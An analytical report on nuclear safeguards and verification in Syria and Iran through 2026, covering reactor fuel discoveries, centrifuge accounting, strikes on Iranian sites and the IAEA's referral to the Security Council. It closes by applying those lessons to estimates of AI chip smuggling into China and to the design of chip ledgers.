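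Inspectors went there in August. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. In its report, the IAEA confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel itself (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

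The 73 tonnes contain about 520 kg of uranium-235, or nearly seven significant quantities. None of it had ever entered Syria's accounts, so it caused no discrepancy in them. The IAEA estimated in 2011 that the reactor had 843 fuel channels, so the 55 tonnes of rods come to about 65 kg per channel, roughly a full load for a reactor of the Yongbyon type. The fuel that reporters asked about in 2008 therefore exists now, though it may not have existed then. According to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), the IAEA also linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities", which partly answers the question about reprocessing.

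Syria's letter may have been prompted by foreign intelligence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had watched a Syrian store called "Site 99" for about two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. American and Israeli officials discussed the site for more than a year. When the Americans raised it with Damascus, Syrian officials said they had not known it held nuclear material. The United States brought in the IAEA only after Israel detected movement nearby and suspected the Syrians of trying to reach the contents.

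Judging by the dates, this is very probably the site Syria declared in July. An American official told Axios that the store held yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and "leftovers" from the reactor project. If it is the same site, the intelligence services had the location right but missed its most important contents, a reactor's worth of finished fuel.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board resolved, with no state objecting, that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Some matters remain open. Inspectors found nothing at two other locations but were still waiting for sample results when the IAEA issued its report (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). Britain's representative supported the resolution but asked for more information on where the uranium had come from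 and urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's part further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

It took 19 years and a change of government to confirm what the photographs had shown in 2007. Nobody can now establish much about Assad's intentions, which Grossi said "cannot be judged". But the fuel and the planned reprocessing make the weapons explanation much stronger than it was when American officials expressed low confidence in it.

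### A letter from Tehran

Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, became public knowledge before it was bombed. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant, for uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent, but did not say where. Four days later, at a summit in Pittsburgh, President Barack Obama, British prime minister Gordon Brown and French president Nicolas Sarkozy announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom.

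American officials told reporters that Western intelligence services had watched Fordow for several years before they were sure of its purpose. The officials believed Iran had written to the IAEA because it had learned that those services knew about the plant. Iran said it had reported the plant voluntarily and earlier than it had to. The timing fits the American account better, but the governments have not published the intelligence behind it.

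As with Syria, the governments kept their suspicions from the inspectors while they built a case. This was understandable, since an early question from the IAEA might have led Iran to abandon the site and start again elsewhere. The delay did less harm than in Syria because the plant was still standing. Inspectors first visited on 26 and 27 October 2009, five weeks after Iran's letter, and found a layout that matched the information governments had by then given them. The plant's two halls had space for 16 cascades totaling about 3,000 centrifuges, but Iran had not yet installed any.

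### Three thousand centrifuges

Obama called the plant's size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program". The argument rests on the plant's enrichment capacity, which is measured in separative work units. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, could do at most about one unit a year, so Fordow would have provided roughly 3,000. A large power reactor needs around 100,000 units a year, so Fordow would have had to run for more than thirty years to make one year's fuel for it.

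The same 3,000 units are much more useful for making a weapon. A plant that starts with natural uranium needs about 5,400 units to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 in 90 per cent enriched uranium, which would have taken Fordow about 21 months. If the plant starts with uranium that Natanz has already enriched to 3.5 per cent, and discards its tails at about the natural concentration, it needs only about 1,500 units, which Fordow could have supplied in six months.

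Critics tended not to mention that the faster route takes nearly 900 kg of low-enriched uranium, and that inspectors were counting the stock at Natanz. Iran would have had to take that material and hope to finish before the world reacted, or find a hidden source of uranium and accept a slower pace. The plant's size shows that it was useless for fuelling reactors and usable for weapons, but it doesn't show what Iran meant to do with it.

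Iran gave another reason for the small size, telling the IAEA that Natanz was under threat of military attack and that it wanted a protected back-up site so that enrichment could continue if Natanz was bombed. A back-up plant doesn't need to feed a reactor, only to preserve skills and keep some machines running. The fear was reasonable. Israel had bombed Osirak in 1981 and Dair Alzour in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked both Natanz and Fordow. A government that fears attack also has a motive to hide a plant's location, although the reporting rules make no exception for that.

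The strongest evidence against Iran's account emerged ten years later. After studying documents from the archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded in 2019 that Iran had originally planned the site, under the name Al Ghadir, to make weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran may have changed the purpose after it reorganized its weapons work in 2003. But if the institute read the documents correctly, critics were right about the site's original purpose.

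### Was Iran late?

Iran argued that the 180-day rule applied. It planned to start the plant in 2011, so under that rule its September 2009 letter was more than a year early. Iran also said that its atomic energy organization had received the site only in the second half of 2007, after Iran had announced in March that year that it was abandoning modified Code 3.1.

The IAEA answered that the modified rule still applied because Iran could not drop it on its own. It also questioned the dates, since commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments told the Agency that design work had begun in 2006, when even Iran accepted that the modified rule was in force. If Iran decided to build the enrichment plant that year, its defence fails even if the rule stopped applying when Iran says it did.

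Iran replied that the early tunnelling was for a general-purpose shelter. An image of a tunnel entrance can't refute that, because it doesn't show what the owner intends to put inside. The IAEA did not determine when work on the plant began, but it held that Iran's failure to declare the plant earlier was inconsistent with its obligations whichever account was true. It also said the late declaration reduced its confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants. In November 2009 the IAEA's Board urged Iran to stop construction.

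The disagreement has continued since the plant was revealed. Iran stopped applying the modified rule again in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule.

### Why centrifuges are hard to see

A centrifuge plant on the scale of Fordow can be built almost anywhere. It doesn't need a river, as the Syrian reactor did, or the large electricity supply that made inspectors suspicious of Iraq's electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya.

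A centrifuge plant is hard to identify by its floor area. By Albright and Hinderstein's measurements, the halls at Natanz had room for one centrifuge in about every 1.3 square metres. At that density, 3,000 centrifuges take up 3,900 square metres, which is a little over half a football pitch and smaller than thousands of ordinary warehouses.

A centrifuge plant also uses little power. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit for modern centrifuges, against about 2,500 for gaseous diffusion, the older method. At the modern rate, producing 3,000 units a year takes an average of 17 kilowatts. Iran's machines were less efficient, but even at ten times that rate the plant would draw about 170 kilowatts, roughly as much as a supermarket. The reactor at Dair Alzour would have released about 150 times that much power as heat.

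Very little uranium escapes from a centrifuge. The gas inside is at lower pressure than the air outside, so a small leak usually lets air in rather than uranium out. This helps explain why air sampling works only at short range.

Putting such a plant underground adds visible signs of tunnelling, such as entrances, roads and heaps of rock. But armies dig tunnels for many reasons, so to identify a centrifuge plant, an intelligence service usually needs other evidence, such as purchase records, intercepted messages or an account from someone who has been inside. Inspectors have no spies and cannot tap telephones. ElBaradei wrote in his memoir, which FDD quotes, that the IAEA was "a beat cop with a blindfold" against governments that hid their work.

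### Fordow under inspection

Once inspectors could enter Fordow, they could see for themselves how Iran was using it. They compared the pipework with the design Iran had declared, installed cameras and seals, measured the uranium and took swipe samples. Iran changed the plant's declared purpose several times, and around the start of 2012 it began enriching uranium there to 20 per cent, well above the 5 per cent in its first letter. The IAEA's reports made these changes public. In November 2022 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, using two cascades of its more advanced IR-6 centrifuges.

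On 21 January 2023 inspectors arrived without notice and found that Iran had connected those two cascades in a way substantially different from the one it had declared. The connections help determine how far a plant can enrich uranium and how quickly its operators can switch to a higher level. Iran was supposed to report such a change in advance. The next day, inspectors took samples at the point where the product leaves the cascades. Some particles contained up to 83.7 per cent uranium-235, not far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer.

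Iran said that the enrichment level had fluctuated unintentionally, either when it began production at 60 per cent or when staff replaced a cylinder of feed gas. This can happen because the level briefly overshoots when the flow through a cascade drops. The IAEA asked for data and reported by the end of May that the information did not contradict Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions about the particles. It had found no stock of uranium enriched to the same level as the particles, which showed only that some of the gas had reached that level, perhaps briefly.

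The innocent explanation for the particles may well be correct, but it doesn't excuse the unreported change to the cascades. The IAEA inspected Fordow more often afterwards, and Iran accepted this.

Inspectors did this with fairly old powers. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but the 1972 model agreement already allowed the IAEA to make some of its routine inspections without notice. At a plant they knew about, the inspectors found the change on the day they arrived and resolved the question of the particles in a little over four months. They could do so only because Iran let them in, and they have not been back inside Fordow since the attacks of June 2025.

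## Iran from 2015 to 2026: centrifuges counted, then lost from view

An enrichment plant the size of Fordow fits in an ordinary warehouse, so the governments negotiating with Iran wanted inspectors to know how many centrifuges it had, wherever it installed them. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, containing about 203 kg of uranium. It would also apply the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 again. In return, the other governments agreed to lift their sanctions over its nuclear programme. The deal took effect in January 2016.

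### Counting the machines

Ordinary material accountancy does not cover mines and ore mills. Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to let the IAEA track all of the country's uranium ore concentrate, mined or imported, until it reached a declared conversion plant. This monitoring was to last 25 years. To supply a hidden enrichment plant, Iran would then also have needed a hidden source of uranium.

Iran also agreed to account for its centrifuges for 20 years by tracking two parts that are hard to make, rotor tubes and bellows. A rotor tube is the thin-walled cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge, and bellows are the flexible joints that connect the sections of a longer rotor. Iran gave the IAEA a list of every tube and bellows it had, and inspectors counted and numbered them. Iran also declared the equipment used to make these parts, such as the machines that wind carbon fibre into tubes, and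 the IAEA monitored it with cameras and seals. Inspectors could then follow the parts through assembly to an enrichment hall or storage.

Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. It kept 6,104 in place, including 5,060 that continued to enrich uranium at Natanz, and moved the rest into IAEA-monitored storage. It could remove a stored machine only to replace a broken one.

This was material accountancy applied to rotors instead of nuclear material. Inspectors can count rotors exactly, so it avoided the measurement errors that occur at a plant like Rokkasho. It also helped test whether Iran's declarations were complete, because a rotor that left the workshop and never arrived at a declared hall or store would be a sign of an undeclared plant, even if the uranium accounts balanced.

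The count covered only the workshops Iran had declared, and Iran had hidden its Kalaye workshop for years. But to evade both counts, a government would have needed a secret uranium supply, conversion plant, rotor factory and enrichment hall, and foreign intelligence services might have found any of them. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the Additional Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year.

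### Why the gap cannot be closed

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. On 23 February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring required by the deal. The cameras in the workshops stayed for a while, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2021 saboteurs damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and some of its cameras. A year later Iran removed 27 cameras that the IAEA had installed under the deal. It let the IAEA put a few back in 2023 but still did not hand over the recordings. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges, because it had not had access to the workshops since February 2021.

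New cameras would not fill the gap in the record. The number of rotors in Iran today is the number at the last reliable count, plus those made since, minus those broken or scrapped. Suppose inspectors counted 10,000 rotors in February 2021 and found 12,000 two years later. Iran might have made 2,000, or made 3,000 and sent 1,000 to a site unknown to inspectors. Cameras installed at the second count would record every rotor made afterward, but they could not show whether the extra 1,000 existed.

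A gap in monitoring does less damage at a uranium store than at a rotor workshop. The store's records still show how much material should be there, so inspectors can weigh it again and, if the total matches, be fairly confident that nobody has removed any. They cannot check a rotor workshop this way, because nobody outside Iran knows how many rotors it made during the gap.

Inspectors could try to estimate the missing production from carbon fibre purchases, workshop logs and interviews with staff. Hooper's team did something similar in South Africa with 15 years of operating records, but those records were complete and the government wanted the IAEA to believe it. Even if Iran helped that much, inspectors could only estimate a range.

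The IAEA lost only part of its view of Iran's nuclear program in 2021. Under the ordinary safeguards agreement, inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants, where they measured the uranium and could see the installed centrifuges. Until June 2025, they mainly lacked information about centrifuges kept elsewhere.

### The stock on 13 June 2025

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. The total was 9,874.9 kg, nearly fifty times the limit in the 2015 deal. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was in uranium hexafluoride and 834.4 kg was in other forms. The table converts the hexafluoride into significant quantities, each containing 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium or 25 kg for the two higher grades. The results are upper limits because the IAEA gives only the maximum enrichment of each grade.

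| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The 440.9 kg in the last row is less than 5 per cent of the total stock but contains more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. That is only a fifth of a significant quantity, so the figure was sound when the bombing started.

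The 60 per cent uranium also makes the missing count of centrifuges more serious. Enriching this uranium to 90 per cent takes only about 60 separative work units per significant quantity, compared with about 5,400 from natural uranium. A cascade of 164 machines, the size of the first one at Natanz, could in theory do this work in under five months, even with Iran's oldest model. At the spacing planned for Natanz, it would take up less floor space than a tennis court. An uncertainty of a few hundred rotors would have mattered little when Iran had only low-enriched uranium, but now that many rotors could be enough for a plant that enriches uranium for a bomb.

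### Strikes and the Cairo agreement

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

The IAEA assessed that the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, including Fordow and both plants at Natanz. Thirteen other declared facilities were undamaged. At the end of July, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month and that the check was already overdue. By 3 September, the agency had still received no accountancy report for any Iranian facility (IAEA, 2025).

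On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It covered all declared facilities and material, and Iran agreed to report on the bombed sites. At the end of that month, the UN sanctions resolutions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force, and Iran announced that the Cairo agreement was void. On 20 November the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to urge Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" with its safeguards agreement. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, notes that according to the IAEA, Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement.

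Iran did let inspectors into undamaged sites. They carried out ten inspections at seven of them in October and November. By late February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), they had visited all 13 at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran still gave no access to the bombed facilities and no reports on them. The accounts therefore remained usable for research reactors and the Bushehr power station, but the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge over the material that mattered most for weapons.

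The IAEA monitored the bombed sites using commercial satellite images. In early February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles could have been clearing rubble, blocking the entrance or taking the uranium away. The 60 per cent stock weighs about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride, so moving it would take few trips. The Agency asked for an inspection, and Iran replied that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

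### The Isfahan enrichment plant

Iran has another enrichment plant somewhere at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran told the IAEA about this plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA asked for immediate access, and Iran agreed to a 13 June visit. Israel began its attacks that day, so the IAEA cancelled the visit.

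The plant is on the IAEA's list of 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, but the Agency does not know exactly where it is, whether it holds nuclear material or whether it has ever operated. In February 2026 Iran said that the plant, too, had been attacked. To check that statement, the IAEA offered to examine the design either at the site or at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran, but Iran did not arrange an examination at either place.

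Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnel network, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. If the plant is there, Iran built it close to where it stored its most highly enriched uranium. Davenport thinks some centrifuges probably survived the bombing and some of those could be in this plant. It might equally be an unfinished hall without centrifuges. This is harder to judge because the IAEA no longer has a centrifuge count and cannot check whether any rotors are unaccounted for.

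Iran's 2009 letter about Fordow also left out the location, but inspectors were inside that plant within five weeks. Nobody has published a confirmed location for the Isfahan site, and by November 2026 inspectors had been waiting 17 months for access.

The old dispute over reporting rules applies here too. Under modified Code 3.1, which the IAEA considers binding on Iran, Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. Under the 180-day rule that Iran prefers, its notice of 12 June would have been in time only if no uranium was due to arrive before about 9 December 2025. The IAEA cannot check whether Iran met either rule without the design information or a visit.

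Safeguards specialists normally classify a facility as declared or undeclared, but the Isfahan plant fits neither category well. Iran has acknowledged that the plant exists, which it had not done for Natanz before 2002. But inspectors cannot find it, so they cannot install a camera, check the pipework or draw up a material balance. Its place on the list gives the IAEA a clear legal right to inspect it, but so far the Agency knows less about what is inside than it once knew about many undeclared sites.

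### War and an interim deal

In February 2026 the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification. The last round took place on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. In March the agency saw in satellite images that the entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr were damaged. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June, but to none of the other sites.

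In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a final deal within 60 days. The only available text is the version an American official read aloud to reporters, which Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides would agree on what to do with the enriched uranium, at minimum "down-blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA".

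Down-blending means diluting enriched uranium with uranium that contains less uranium-235. To bring 440.9 kg from 60 per cent enrichment to 5 per cent, Iran would need to mix in about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium. Down-blending would also have helped with accounting, because inspectors would have measured the stock as it went into the mixture and compared the total with their last figure.

A shortfall would have been hard to interpret, though, because bombing could have burst containers or buried them out of reach, and Iran could have moved some of the uranium before or after the strikes. A tenth of the 60 per cent stock contains about 26 kg of uranium-235, so if inspectors could not tell whether explosions had scattered that tenth, they could not rule out the diversion of a significant quantity.

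Iran also agreed to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme until a final deal. This promise was impossible to verify because nobody outside Iran knew how much uranium it had left, where the uranium was or how many centrifuges could still run.

On 24 June, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, but the visits did not happen. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said the United States violated the memorandum and resumed its attacks three weeks after signing it. His account of who broke the deal is one-sided, but the fighting did resume. In the week of the September Board meeting, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

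### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. The Board had last done so in 2006.

Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) explains that the referral followed from the June 2025 finding of non-compliance. It was mainly about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, rather than the bombed sites. Inspectors had investigated the traces for years without getting a satisfactory explanation. The referral therefore concerned whether Iran's declarations were complete, and by then the IAEA could no longer confirm that they were correct either.

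An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), said that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks can't explain the original finding of non-compliance, which the Board adopted the day before they began. His claim is stronger for the present lack of access, which did result from the attacks.

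Najafi argued more carefully, on legal grounds, that the Board needs credible evidence of a breach and that in decades of inspections the IAEA had never reported that Iran had diverted material. The IAEA had indeed made no such report, but Iran's safeguards agreement sets a lower threshold. The Board can act if the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has been diverted, and in June 2025 the Board found that the IAEA could not verify this. The rule puts the burden on the state because inspectors kept away from a stockpile could never prove that someone had taken part of it. Najafi also pointed out that the Board closed its file on Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, but the 2025 finding was about Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019.

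The Security Council is unlikely to act. After the 2006 referral, it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. This time Russia and China oppose the referral itself, and either can veto a resolution. The Council met on 27 October, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi again asked Iran for access there.

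### Inspection under threat of attack

Iran says it is unable, rather than unwilling, to carry out its safeguards obligations. Najafi told the Board that two rounds of attacks had made safe access to the facilities "materially impossible", and pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He also cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend a treaty obligation if events make it impossible to perform or fundamentally change the circumstances. In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

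The IAEA replied in February 2026 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats" and could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States took the same position in September. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), the Agency had repeatedly made clear that there was "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out and that it could return at short notice.

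Iran's concern about safety is reasonable. Israel began bombing on the day inspectors were due at the Isfahan plant, and the second war started two days after a round of talks that Grossi attended. The statement by the four governments, one of which was carrying out the attacks, avoids part of the problem, because a site can have no technical hazards and still be a target.

But danger to inspectors does not explain why Iran has not sent written reports. Its safeguards agreement requires it to report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their material, which it could do without anyone visiting them. The demand for a special protocol is also weak, since Iran signed one in Cairo and then did not carry it out. Najafi also weakened his legal argument by relying on rules that permit suspension while insisting that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations.

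A better reason for silence is that reporting the uranium's location could help someone bomb or seize it. Iran raised this concern about confidentiality in a letter to the IAEA, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The IAEA has to protect what states tell it but cannot guarantee that nothing will leak, and a state under attack has more to lose from a leak than one at peace. However, a government moving uranium to a hidden plant would also want secrecy, and inspectors cannot tell the two motives apart from outside.

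The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 recorded little progress. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, but that it would fully resume safeguards "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". The Agency encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps that would let inspectors return. It believed that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still at one site, presumably the Isfahan tunnels, but could not verify this. The Agency knew even less about the remaining material, which amounted to up to 240 kg, or nearly six significant quantities.

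At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments again pressed Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The only inspections of the previous three months had been at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. In December, Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorized talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

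## AI chip smuggling as a test of chip accounting

Inspectors can count AI chips exactly, so the chips are more like Iran's centrifuge rotors than its uranium. But a count reveals a loss only when compared with a reliable record of how many chips there should be, and nobody has such a record for the world's AI chips.

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications at once. Multiplication is most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The industry often calls these chips GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because the design grew out of graphics cards. Chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

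An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip nearly 8,000 years, but 30,000 chips could finish it in just over three months. Developers of large models therefore need thousands of chips, and only a few companies can make these chips. This is why some researchers want governments to account for chips much as they account for plutonium.

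Chip accounting means keeping and checking a record of where each AI chip is and who holds it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report, suggests combining a central chip registry with a technical check on the chips' location.

No international body keeps such a ledger. The nearest available test is the US effort to keep advanced chips out of China, which began in October 2022. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, and its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them. But a policy researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. Smuggling figures therefore show how many chips go missing without a full ledger, and are only indirect evidence of how well one would work.

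### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The research group arrived at this figure by estimating the trade from both ends.

For the export-side estimate, its analysts listed indictments and press investigations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25 per cent of diverted chips are detected, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. They are very unsure of this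 figure, and give a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The resulting estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but explicitly places only $510 million worth there. The other case, involving about 111,000 H100-equivalents at a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed, is based on journalism.

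At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count the dealers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, the total is 120,000. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which raises the total to about 146,000. For the whole period, the median estimate from the Chinese end is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

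Averaging the estimates from the two ends produces a narrower range than either end alone and raises the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Some cases appear on both lists, and both estimates rely heavily on press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an earlier estimate for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model extrapolates from known cases along two routes. Shell companies buy small lots from resellers, while cloud companies set up as fronts buy large lots and re-export part of them. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data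 patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI converted the CNAS figures to make them comparable with its own. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
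| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The two estimates for 2024 are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS work. In 2025, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, while their total computing capacity tripled because smugglers had moved to newer chips. A ledger that recorded only the number of chips would have missed most of the growth in capacity.

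### A missing 50,000 GPUs

The public figures for Megaspeed are the closest thing in the chip trade to a nuclear material balance. A press investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of some 86,000. With no opening stock and no recorded shipments out, the counterpart of material unaccounted for (MUF) is:

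**0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000**

The 50,000 missing GPUs are 37 per cent of everything Megaspeed received. Measurement error can't explain their absence, although it might explain missing plutonium at Rokkasho. The GPUs may have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, somebody may have resold them, or the import records may be wrong.

The gap therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed in late November 2026, but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that no charges or court filings were public as of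 1 December.

Nvidia's sales records should have made an early check easy. On 1 December, members of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 hours. Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to a summary by the Republican majority cited in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The company presumably has the number, since Commerce Department investigators asked for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025.

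Those investigators had begun looking at Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia says it never received a formal warning. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, voluntarily by its own account. If Nvidia's account is right, the government withheld its suspicion from people who could have helped test it, the same mistake intelligence agencies made when they kept quiet about Syria's reactor.

### Where a chip ledger would go wrong

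Chips should be at least as easy to count as sealed fuel assemblies. They carry serial numbers, and counting them doesn't require estimating how much material is left in pipes, as accounting for bulk nuclear material can. The errors in a chip ledger would come from wrong or missing records.

A serial number on a label identifies a chip only while the label and the chip stay together. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the US House of Representatives in 2025, described reports that smugglers copied serial numbers to deceive inspectors. If a server is running in China while a dummy in Malaysia carries a copy of its label, an inspector in Malaysia will find every serial number on the list even though the real server is missing. Inspectors would do better to verify a chip's identity electronically, using a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, which is much harder to copy than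 a label.

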